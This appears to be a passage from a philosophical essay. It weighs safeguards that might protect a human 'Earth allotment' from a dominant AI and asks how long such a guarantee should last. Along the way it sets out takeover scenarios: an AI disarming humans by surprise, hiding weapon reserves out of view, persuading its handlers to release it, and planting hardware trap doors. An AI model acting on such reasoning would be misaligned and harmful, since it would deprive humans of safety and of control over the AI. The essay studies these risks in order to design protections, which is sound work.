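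Whether several AIs are safer than one depends on what each can do alone. Suppose there are three, and each has a 1 per cent chance of wanting the Earth in a given year, independently of the others. If all three had to agree before taking it, the annual chance of withdrawal would be one in a million. If any of them could take it alone, the chance would be about 3 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a single AI.

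An AI that wanted to live on the Earth or mine it would need years, and other parties could interfere. An AI that only wanted to deny the planet to a rival might need just one large asteroid. Interference by other parties is therefore better at preventing conquest than destruction.

The AIs might also agree with each other to take the allotment back. Congress, the President and the Supreme Court were supposed to check each other, but all three took part in the loss of the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache land. This happened within the 150 years that Peterson and colleagues admire. The tribes were not one of the powers that the Constitution balanced, so the three branches could settle the matter without them. Humans on the allotment could be in the same position if AIs that had copied each other's designs came to want similar things.

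A balance between AIs could thus pass the probability test if their wishes were really independent and the Earth were hard to destroy. Whether it would pass the control test is less clear. By Kolodny's test, no single AI would dominate humans, since the allotment would survive even if any one of them turned hostile. But humans would have no control over the balance, which could disappear if one AI conquered the others.

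### Humans who can resist

Humans could also keep some power of their own, such as weapons, hidden shelters or the ability to shut down something the AI needed. They could not hope to win a war against an AI that controlled the Solar System, but they might be able to make the Earth not worth taking, because it would be worth so little to the AI.

Suppose the AI values the Earth at half a billionth of everything it has, roughly the planet's share of the Sun's light. If humans had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying a thousandth of its possessions in response to an attack, its expected loss would be a billionth of the total, twice what it would gain by taking the Earth. Even very weak humans could therefore deter a selfish AI, provided that it made this calculation and could not disarm them by surprise.

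The same calculation can work against humans. Suppose there was also a one-in-a-million chance each year that they would do this damage unprovoked. The AI would then expect to lose a billionth of its wealth every year by leaving them armed, but only once by attacking, so it would do better to attack immediately. Deterrence works only if the AI is confident that humans would use their weapons when attacked and never otherwise, and humans have found it hard to convince even each other of that.

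In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues think that a dominant institution would have to stop others from acquiring significant military power, including defences, and from escaping into space to build a rival. This is the usual way of making an AI's values secure, and an AI that followed it would remove humans' ability to resist.

Some defences don't depend on strength. Peterson and colleagues point out that people can prove mathematically that certain software is secure, and that the proof holds however intelligent the attacker is. The core of the seL4 operating system is one example. Humans could use such software to build a lock that no AI could open by clever reasoning, perhaps one that stopped machines near Earth from firing without the approval of several governments.

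This lock would help less than it seems. A proof about software holds only if the hardware is sound, but a manufacturer could hide a trap door in a chip, and an AI that made all the chips would be well placed to do so. Nick Bostrom has also suggested that a superintelligence could talk its handlers into releasing it. Peterson and colleagues find that degree of gullibility implausible, but there would be many handlers over the centuries, and enough of them would have to resist every time. The biggest problem is that the lock would control only the machines that had it, and the AI could build others.

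Human capacity can pass the control test if it works, since humans could then stop a withdrawal for reasons of their own. But it may still fail the probability test. Weapons that could hurt a ruling AI could also kill most humans, and a population that could switch off the system protecting it from asteroids might do so by mistake or in a quarrel. Capacity is also likely to decay. Peterson and colleagues believe that software security measures rarely spread if they cost even 3 per cent more, and people who had been safe for three centuries would probably be no more willing to pay for defences.

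### Time and the means to carry on alone

The last kind of guarantee would make withdrawal less disastrous rather than less likely. The AI could give, say, two hundred years' notice, and humans could keep what they would need to manage on their own, including seeds, factories, technical knowledge and somewhere else to live. Having these would also protect them from neglect.

A promise of notice has the same weakness as a promise not to withdraw, but distance can ensure some notice. Suppose the AI kept everything that could harm the Earth at least d light years away. Ships travelling at a fraction v of the speed of light would take d/v years to arrive, and the light from their launch would take d years, so people watching the sky would have d × (1/v − 1) years of warning. From 10 light years away, ships at half the speed of light would give 10 years of warning, but ships at 99 per cent of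 it would give only about five weeks. The AI would also have to prove that it had left nothing harmful closer.

If the allotment were far enough away, an outside AI could not come back at all. The online post *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* proposes that every person now alive be able to choose a life in a separate galaxy where artificial general intelligence is banned. ("Fooming" is slang for an AI rapidly improving itself.) Nothing outside could affect what happened there, perhaps because the expansion of the universe had carried the galaxy out of reach. People might sleep in cold storage for a very long time before waking on a planet much like the Earth. There are roughly ten reachable galaxies for each person alive, so a single galaxy for everyone who chose to go would be a small request.

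This is the only one of these guarantees that could make an outside AI permanently unable to interfere, whatever it wanted. But one AI would have to go with the humans to enforce the ban, and the author accepts that it would probably have to stay more capable than them forever. Because they could not escape this AI, their safety would depend on whether its values stayed fixed. The author mentions the worry that it might develop other interests and claim most of the galaxy.

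The proposal also includes no help in a disaster, so nobody would stop people there who were about to kill themselves with engineered viruses. Only people now alive would get to choose, and their descendants would have to live with the choice. The author considers alternatives, such as a ban lasting only 100 or 1,000 years, or copying a person so that one version could stay behind. The author also agrees with critics that an AI rapidly improving itself would not preserve the option, even if its makers tried to ensure that it did.

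Cosmic expansion does not protect people on Earth from an AI that controls the Solar System, because the AI is already close by. Self-sufficiency could still improve the result on both tests, because withdrawing supplies would no longer push people below the threshold, and the AI could not get its way by threatening to withdraw them. But self-sufficiency would not stop the AI from taking the planet, and people would then need another home that the AI could not reach.

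### Which guarantees work together?

In the table, "maybe" means that the result depends on conditions that humans might not be able to secure.

| Guarantee | Probability test | Control test | Main way it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed AI values | Maybe, for very long periods | No, unless the AI cannot act otherwise | The AI fixes the wrong values, or all copies share a flaw |
| Rights that others enforce | Maybe | Only if the enforcers answer to humans | The enforcers agree to make an exception |
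| Several AIs in balance | Maybe | Partly | One wins, all agree, or one destroys the Earth |
| Human capacity to resist | Probably not alone | Yes, while it works | The AI disarms humans, or they harm themselves |
| Notice and self-reliance | Only for the loss of supplies | Partly | The AI takes the planet itself |

Fixed values mainly make the AI less likely to want the Earth, while most of the other safeguards make it less likely to succeed if it tries to take it. The control test depends only on the chance of success, so fixed values can pass the probability test and fail the control test, while human capacity can do the reverse.

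A barrier alone is weak over long periods, because an AI that wanted the Earth would try more than once. It is much more useful if the AI wants the Earth only briefly.

Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that an AI's values will go wrong, and that other AIs will then correct it within ten years. With no barrier, the annual chance of withdrawal is 1 in 100,000, which is too high for the allotment to have a 95 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. If a barrier limits each yearly attempt to a 1 per cent chance of success, the AI has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding before the others correct it. The annual chance of withdrawal then falls to about 1 in a million, which is well within the limit. So fixed values, several AIs and some obstacle to seizing the Earth could together pass the probability test, even if none of them would alone.

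Fixing values would rule out rival AIs and armed humans as safeguards if it required one institution that nobody could challenge. Finnveden and colleagues describe an alternative in which groups that disagree but are willing to compromise jointly design AI systems that embody the compromise, and give those systems the military power to enforce it. Several AI powers could protect the Earth this way by jointly building an AI guard whose only job was to keep all of them out.

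Such a guard would have to be strong enough to take the Earth itself, as Drexler's shields would. For the guard to pass the control test, humans would need a say in its instructions that neither it nor the powers behind it could override. For example, the guard could need human approval to renew its authority, and each AI power could be ready to stop a guard that kept operating without that approval. Humans would not need to be strong for this to work, but their approval would have to be necessary, and each power would need a reason to notice when another tried to bypass them.

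This combination would pass the looser republican version of the control test, which accepts control by allies or well-designed laws, but not the stricter version. Against a far stronger party, the stricter version seems impossible to pass unless humans greatly increase their own abilities or live where the AI can't reach them. The looser version may be achievable, but only if the AIs remain separate powers.

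Before any AI is dominant, humans still have something to bargain with and can help design the powers that would check each other. Once a single AI is dominant, only it can bind itself, and by Hobbes's argument a law or promise would not bind it. It would have to give up some of its power irreversibly, for example by dividing itself into independent powers that could not reunite.

### What variant C would need

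The combinations above suggest what variant C would involve at a minimum.

- No single AI, and no group of AIs that is likely to form, can take or ruin the Earth simply by deciding to.
- The AI cannot remove the safeguard, and it does not appoint those who interpret it or judge whether it has broken it.
- Changes to the allotment need the consent of the humans who live on it, under a procedure that they run and with accurate information. The government that wanted the Kiowa and Comanche land should not have been the one counting signatures.
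- The guarantee covers whatever humans need to stay above the threshold. If that includes supplies from the AI, humans also have the means to replace them and enough notice to do so.
- Humans can check that all this is still true without relying on the AI's word.
- The remaining chance of loss from every source, including accidents and human mistakes, stays within the limit that the probability test sets for the stated period.

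A planet could meet the first five conditions but not the last, perhaps because a war between its guardians was too likely. It could also meet only the last, as in variant B.

For a single successor AI, the condition about checking may be the hardest to meet. The AI could dismantle its weapons while humans watched, but it could easily hide a small reserve among the asteroids, or around another star where no human could look. If several AIs had reasons to expose each other, humans would have a better chance of finding out about a hidden reserve, but they would have to judge which AIs to believe.

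## How long a guarantee can humanity reasonably ask for?

The probability test needs a stated period, and the obvious choice is for ever. But it may seem unreasonable to insist on a permanent guarantee from an AI. Humanity has always lived with asteroids, volcanoes and epidemics, and more recently with nuclear weapons, and nobody ever guaranteed its survival. The objection is stronger if life on a revocable allotment would be safer than life before it.

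### How safe was humanity before?

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have survived to estimate the chance that natural causes will wipe out humanity in a given year. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual chance of extinction had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, so the true figure is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 it would have been one in ten, so the true figure is probably lower than that too. The genus *Homo* has lasted about 2 million years, so by the same reasoning the annual chance is probably below 1 in 870,000.

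Only survivors can do this calculation, so a long record might just be luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if extinction were very likely, the few species that lived to develop science would mostly have done so early and would look back on a short record, whereas ours is long. The reply fails if a species needs a nearly fixed and very long time to develop science, but they find that implausible. Some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

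Their bound covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen, which leaves out nuclear war and engineered diseases. For those we have little except expert judgement, which *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reviews. Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, and a 2008 survey of experts gave a 19 per cent chance of extinction before 2100. Critics think some of Ord's figures are too high. More recently, the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, put the chance that misaligned AI kills everyone at between 10 and 30 per cent. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, adds that scientists in general are far from agreeing.

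Much of this risk comes from AI. Ord puts the risk from AI at one in ten and the total at one in six, but an AI that has taken control should not be credited with removing the risk of an AI takeover. If we treat the AI risk as independent of the others and remove it, about a 7 per cent chance per century remains, or 1 in 1,300 a year. Ord also counts the permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, so some people would count the Earth allotment itself as one.

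The table shows what each risk would amount to if it never changed. The withdrawal figures are assumptions.

| Risk | Annual chance | Over 80 years | Over 10,000 years | Over a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction, upper bound from *Homo sapiens* | 1 in 87,000 | 0.09% | 11% | practically 100% |
| Natural extinction, upper bound from the genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 0.009% | 1.1% | 68% |
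| Ord's estimate without AI | 1 in 1,300 | 6% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| Withdrawal, higher assumption | 1 in 2,000 | 4% | 99% | practically 100% |
| Withdrawal, lower assumption | 1 in 100,000 | 0.08% | 10% | practically 100% |

A revocable allotment could be safer than the present century, even with a 1 in 2,000 chance of withdrawal each year, but only if the AI also removes most of the other risks. In the Earth allotment, the AI does not interfere on Earth, so humans would keep their missiles and laboratories, and the chance of withdrawal would add to the dangers they already face. Diverting asteroids would help very little because that risk is already tiny.

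To remove the larger risks, the AI would have to control some of what humans do. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, includes such an arrangement. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, AIs that fully share human aims would take over the "sovereignty layer" of government. Humans would still decide policy, but the AIs would, for example, refuse to launch nuclear missiles for someone attempting a coup. People on such an allotment would be safer from each other but more dependent on the AI.

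There is also far more evidence about humanity's safety from nature than about the safety of an allotment. Humans have survived natural risks for at least 200,000 years. If an allotment had lasted 200 years, the same calculation would only make it unlikely that its annual chance of ending was above about 1 in 87.

### Why past danger does not settle the matter

Even if the allotment were safer overall, that would not mean humans should accept a promise with an end date. A permanent guarantee would cover what the AI does and would not require it to make humanity immortal, just as a landlord can promise never to evict a tenant without promising that the house will never burn down. Humans can ask an AI for such a promise, though they cannot ask it of natural threats such as asteroids, and the AI would give up almost nothing by making it.

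We can also learn little from the survival record about dangers from a more capable party. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that our own lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction. Those species had also survived for a long time, and they could not have foreseen the danger from us by looking at their record with asteroids and volcanoes.

It makes no difference to someone who dies whether an asteroid or an AI killed them. If the AI lowers the total risk, that is a good reason to prefer the allotment to life before it, but it doesn't justify accepting the part of the risk that the AI could easily remove, just as a surgeon who halves a patient's chance of dying still has to wash her hands.

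Another reply is that humans could work to reduce many of the old risks. Astronomers have identified the paths of 95 per cent of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and Ord estimates the chance that one of that size hits the Earth in the next century at 1 in 120,000. Governments have cut the number of nuclear warheads from over 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,500. This reply is weaker for nearly all of those 200,000 years, when nobody could do anything about an asteroid, and human effort also created the warheads.

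Still, the ability to reduce risks matters over long periods, because humanity has a chance of lasting forever only if the annual risks fall quickly enough. People who can study a danger and act on it may be able to reduce it. On a revocable allotment, they could try to please the AI or limit its power, but if the limits failed, pleasing it would be their only way to try to reduce the risk.

### One person's risk and humanity's risk

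If the allotment has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being withdrawn each year, someone who lives for 80 years has about a 0.08 per cent chance of seeing that happen. Most people would probably accept that, given the other risks to their lives. But the chance that the allotment survives for a million years is only about 1 in 22,000.

The risk to each person would never grow, so no generation would have a strong personal complaint about it. If the arrangement is still objectionable, that must be because humanity's survival matters in addition to each person's security.

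Some writers distrust this second claim. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe critics who think that concern for humanity as a whole, or for people who may never exist, draws attention away from people suffering now, particularly marginalised and indigenous peoples. Others object that treating humanity as a single agent hides how unequally people share both responsibility and danger. This matters for the allotment because negotiators might accept a poorer share for living people in return for a longer guarantee. That would be a reason to let no one fall below the sufficiency threshold for the sake of humanity's claim, but not a reason to ignore the claim.

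The two claims would also differ less if medicine ended ageing, as Astral Codex Ten expects in the scenario. Even if the risk of withdrawal were 1 in 100,000 a year, a person who could live for 10,000 years would face about a 10 per cent chance of it in her lifetime.

### Four possible periods

The case for guaranteeing only a lifetime is that only living people can make a claim now. If nobody else were ever born, there would be no future people to complain. For the allotment to have a 95 per cent chance of lasting 80 years, the annual chance of withdrawal could be up to about 1 in 1,600, the least demanding of the four limits.

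However, children would be born in the meantime. If the AI gave each of them the same promise, somebody with a valid guarantee would always be alive, and the AI could never take back the Earth while people went on having children. A firm lifetime guarantee for everyone ever born is therefore permanent. The AI could avoid this by covering only the people alive at the start, but then a child born fifty years later could lose everything in middle age, although she needed the Earth as much as her parents did.

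A guarantee for a few generations, say 250 years, would let people plant forests, found cities and expect their grandchildren to live well. It would require the annual chance of losing the allotment to be below about 1 in 4,900. An end date would also force a review, which is useful because nobody can foresee what people will need in three centuries. William MacAskill's research organisation, Forethought, recommends in *How to Make the Future Better* that new arrangements for governing the world be explicitly temporary. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* gives the example of Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global communications satellite network. Intelsat began under interim agreements, which made other countries more willing to join. Negotiations for definitive agreements started after five years, and these came into force four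 years later.

This is good advice for parties who can still bargain when an agreement runs out. Humans on the allotment might have nothing to offer after 250 years, so they could lose it when the agreement ends.

A third possibility is to guarantee the allotment for as long as humanity would otherwise have lasted, so that the AI does not leave humanity worse off than if the AI had never existed. But nobody knows how long that is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that the median human-like species in the fossil record lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the record, and that *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million. If the human-made risk stayed at 1 in 1,300 a year, humanity would have lasted only another 1,300 years on average. It might also have spread to other stars and lasted far longer than any earlier species.

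The rationale is doubtful too. A doctor who cures a fatal disease does not gain the right to kill the patient on the day she would have died. Likewise, if the AI saved humans from a war that would have destroyed them in 1,300 years, it would not be entitled to the Earth after those 1,300 years.

The case for a guarantee with no end date is that any fixed term would eventually leave a generation unprotected, though its members would need food and homes as much as the first generation did and have the same claim to them. A permanent guarantee would have to let humans leave the Earth, because the Sun will make the planet uninhabitable for animals within several billion years.

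For the allotment to have a 95 per cent chance of lasting for ever, the annual chances of withdrawal could add up to only about 5 per cent over all future years, which nobody could verify. But a promise can have no end date without being certain to be kept. It seems reasonable to ask for such a promise, and to ask that the chance of the AI breaking it be no higher than the natural extinction risk humans already faced, which was probably below 1 in 870,000 a year. At that rate, there would be about a 99 per cent chance of the AI keeping its promise for 10,000 years and a 32 per cent chance for a million. Humans would then be asking for no more safety from the AI than they already had from nature, which answers the objection that permanence is too much to demand.

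### What permanence could cost

A permanent guarantee might fix in place much more than the boundary of the allotment. One danger is that it would preserve one generation's division of wealth. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* explains how this could happen even if no rule required it. If everyone had equally good AI investment advisers, everyone's capital would grow at the same rate. Someone who started with a thousand times as much as her neighbour would still have a thousand times as much after a million years, however rich both had become.

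The epilogue to *AI 2040* caused a dispute about this in July 2026. As critics describe it, people receive claims to resources in space and can sell them, so those who were already wealthy can buy other people's galaxies and keep them permanently. Everyone is rich by today's standards, and the scenario presents the remaining inequality as a tolerable flaw in an otherwise wonderful outcome.

The main criticism is that lifespan is at stake as well as luxury. Energy and matter could be used to extend life, so the owner of a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one. Critics also point out that people still die of poverty in rich countries today. They fear that a known cut-off date would encourage everyone to grab what they could before it and resist safety measures that delayed their reward.

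Defenders reply that such inequality is acceptable if everyone can live in comfort and peace. Some also doubt that ownership would become so concentrated. In the discussion under the announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A*, one commenter suggests there might not be enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of the claims. *On owning galaxies* raises a more basic doubt about whether property rights would survive superintelligence at all. Even a strong critic of the epilogue ranks the scenario among the best 5 per cent of possible futures.

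Critics have proposed two changes to the plan. People could receive shares they may not sell, just as American workers may not sell their Social Security benefits. When Russia gave its citizens tradeable shares in state companies in the 1990s, many sold them cheaply, and a small group gained control within a decade. Or the first generation could leave most resources undivided, so that later people could correct its mistakes. The scenario's supplement mentions releasing 10 per cent immediately, 10 per cent after a century and 10 per cent after a millennium.

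Whether guaranteeing the Earth allotment would lock in the first division of land depends on what exactly the AI promises. If it promised the planet to humanity as a whole and left people to decide who owned what, later generations could divide it differently. If it protected every individual's title to land, even against human governments, the first generation's rich families could keep their land forever.

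Permanence could also bind later humans to a settlement made quickly and with little knowledge. *Carving up the future* recalls that Spain and Portugal divided the Americas between them within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493, without maps, which is why Brazilians speak Portuguese. The boundary of the Earth allotment could last far longer, and it might exclude later people who wanted to live elsewhere or change their bodies. Over a million years, humans might evolve into another species, so the word "humans" in the guarantee could itself become a problem.

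Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) discusses a similar difficulty. It proposes putting a superintelligent guard in every settled star system to stop people from seizing others' resources, destroying the universe or causing vast suffering. The paper acknowledges that this would lock in the guards' rules. Rules that are too broad and too hard to change could prevent moral progress, but people with bad aims could alter rules that are too easy to change. The paper suggests updating the rules by a vote, and perhaps switching the guards off once the settled galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect each other.

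Humans could even do the binding themselves. A commenter under the *AI 2040* announcement imagines religious believers telling their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and others doing the same to prove their loyalty. Another commenter doubts that any such community would stay the same for more than a few hundred years. If the first commenter is right, humans left entirely alone in their allotment might still end up unable to change their minds.

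Finally, a permanent guarantee could leave AIs worse off, if they have moral standing. If the digital minds that Shulman and Bostrom describe can have lives below their own sufficiency threshold, a sufficientarian cannot give priority only to humans. Suppose that only the Earth's resources could bring a billion digital minds up to the threshold, while humans had far more than enough. Humans would have a weak claim to the surplus, but a permanent guarantee would let them keep it. This conflict is unlikely for a very long time, because the AI would have the rest of the universe to use first.

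There may also be practical reasons to recognise AI claims. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in the *Virginia Law Review*, use game theory to argue that under present law humans and AIs are probably in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by destroying or permanently disempowering the other, whatever the other does, although both would lose heavily from the conflict. To make humans safer, Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property and make contracts, as companies can. Their argument applies mainly before a takeover, and in the Earth allotment scenario the AI has already won. But if they are right, a settlement giving humans permanent rights and AIs none would probably be harder to agree on.

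### A guarantee that only humans can give up

A one-sided guarantee could reduce these drawbacks. The AI could never withdraw the allotment, but humans could change the rules on it, exchange it for something else or give it up. Tenure works similarly, since a professor can resign but the university cannot dismiss her at will.

This would deal with most of the worry about binding later humans. They could rewrite their laws, move to another planet or accept help that their ancestors had refused, but they would still need the AI's agreement to get a larger share. It would also stop the AI from freezing the division of wealth, since humans could redistribute land by their own procedures. But it would not make them do so, and a rich minority that controlled those procedures could still keep its advantage for a very long time.

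The right to give up the allotment creates a new risk, because one generation could give it up on behalf of all later ones. Suppose each generation of 25 years had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing this. Over 10,000 years, the chance of losing the allotment this way would be about 33 per cent, more than three times the risk from an AI with a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of withdrawal. An AI that could not take the Earth by force would also have a reason to persuade people to surrender it. Such persuasion can go badly, as it did when commissioners collected signatures from the Kiowa and Comanche.

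Humans could reduce this risk by making some changes harder than others. A majority could change any rule that a later majority could restore, while giving up the Earth would require, say, three votes held thirty years apart. Individuals could still leave without ending the guarantee for everyone else. These delays would sometimes stop a generation from making a good exchange, but without them a generation could make a bad one that it could not undo.

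The one-sided guarantee does nothing for the claims of AIs, and it may make their position worse. Later AI systems would have to keep a promise that they had not made and could not change, which is what humans object to on behalf of their own descendants. The AI could offer humans something in return for part of the Earth, but humans would be free to refuse even if other minds needed the land far more. We could add an exception for such emergencies, but if the AI decided when it applied, the AI would again be able to withdraw the allotment. If humans decided, the other minds would depend on human good will, but that is a much smaller danger while the AI controls almost everything else.
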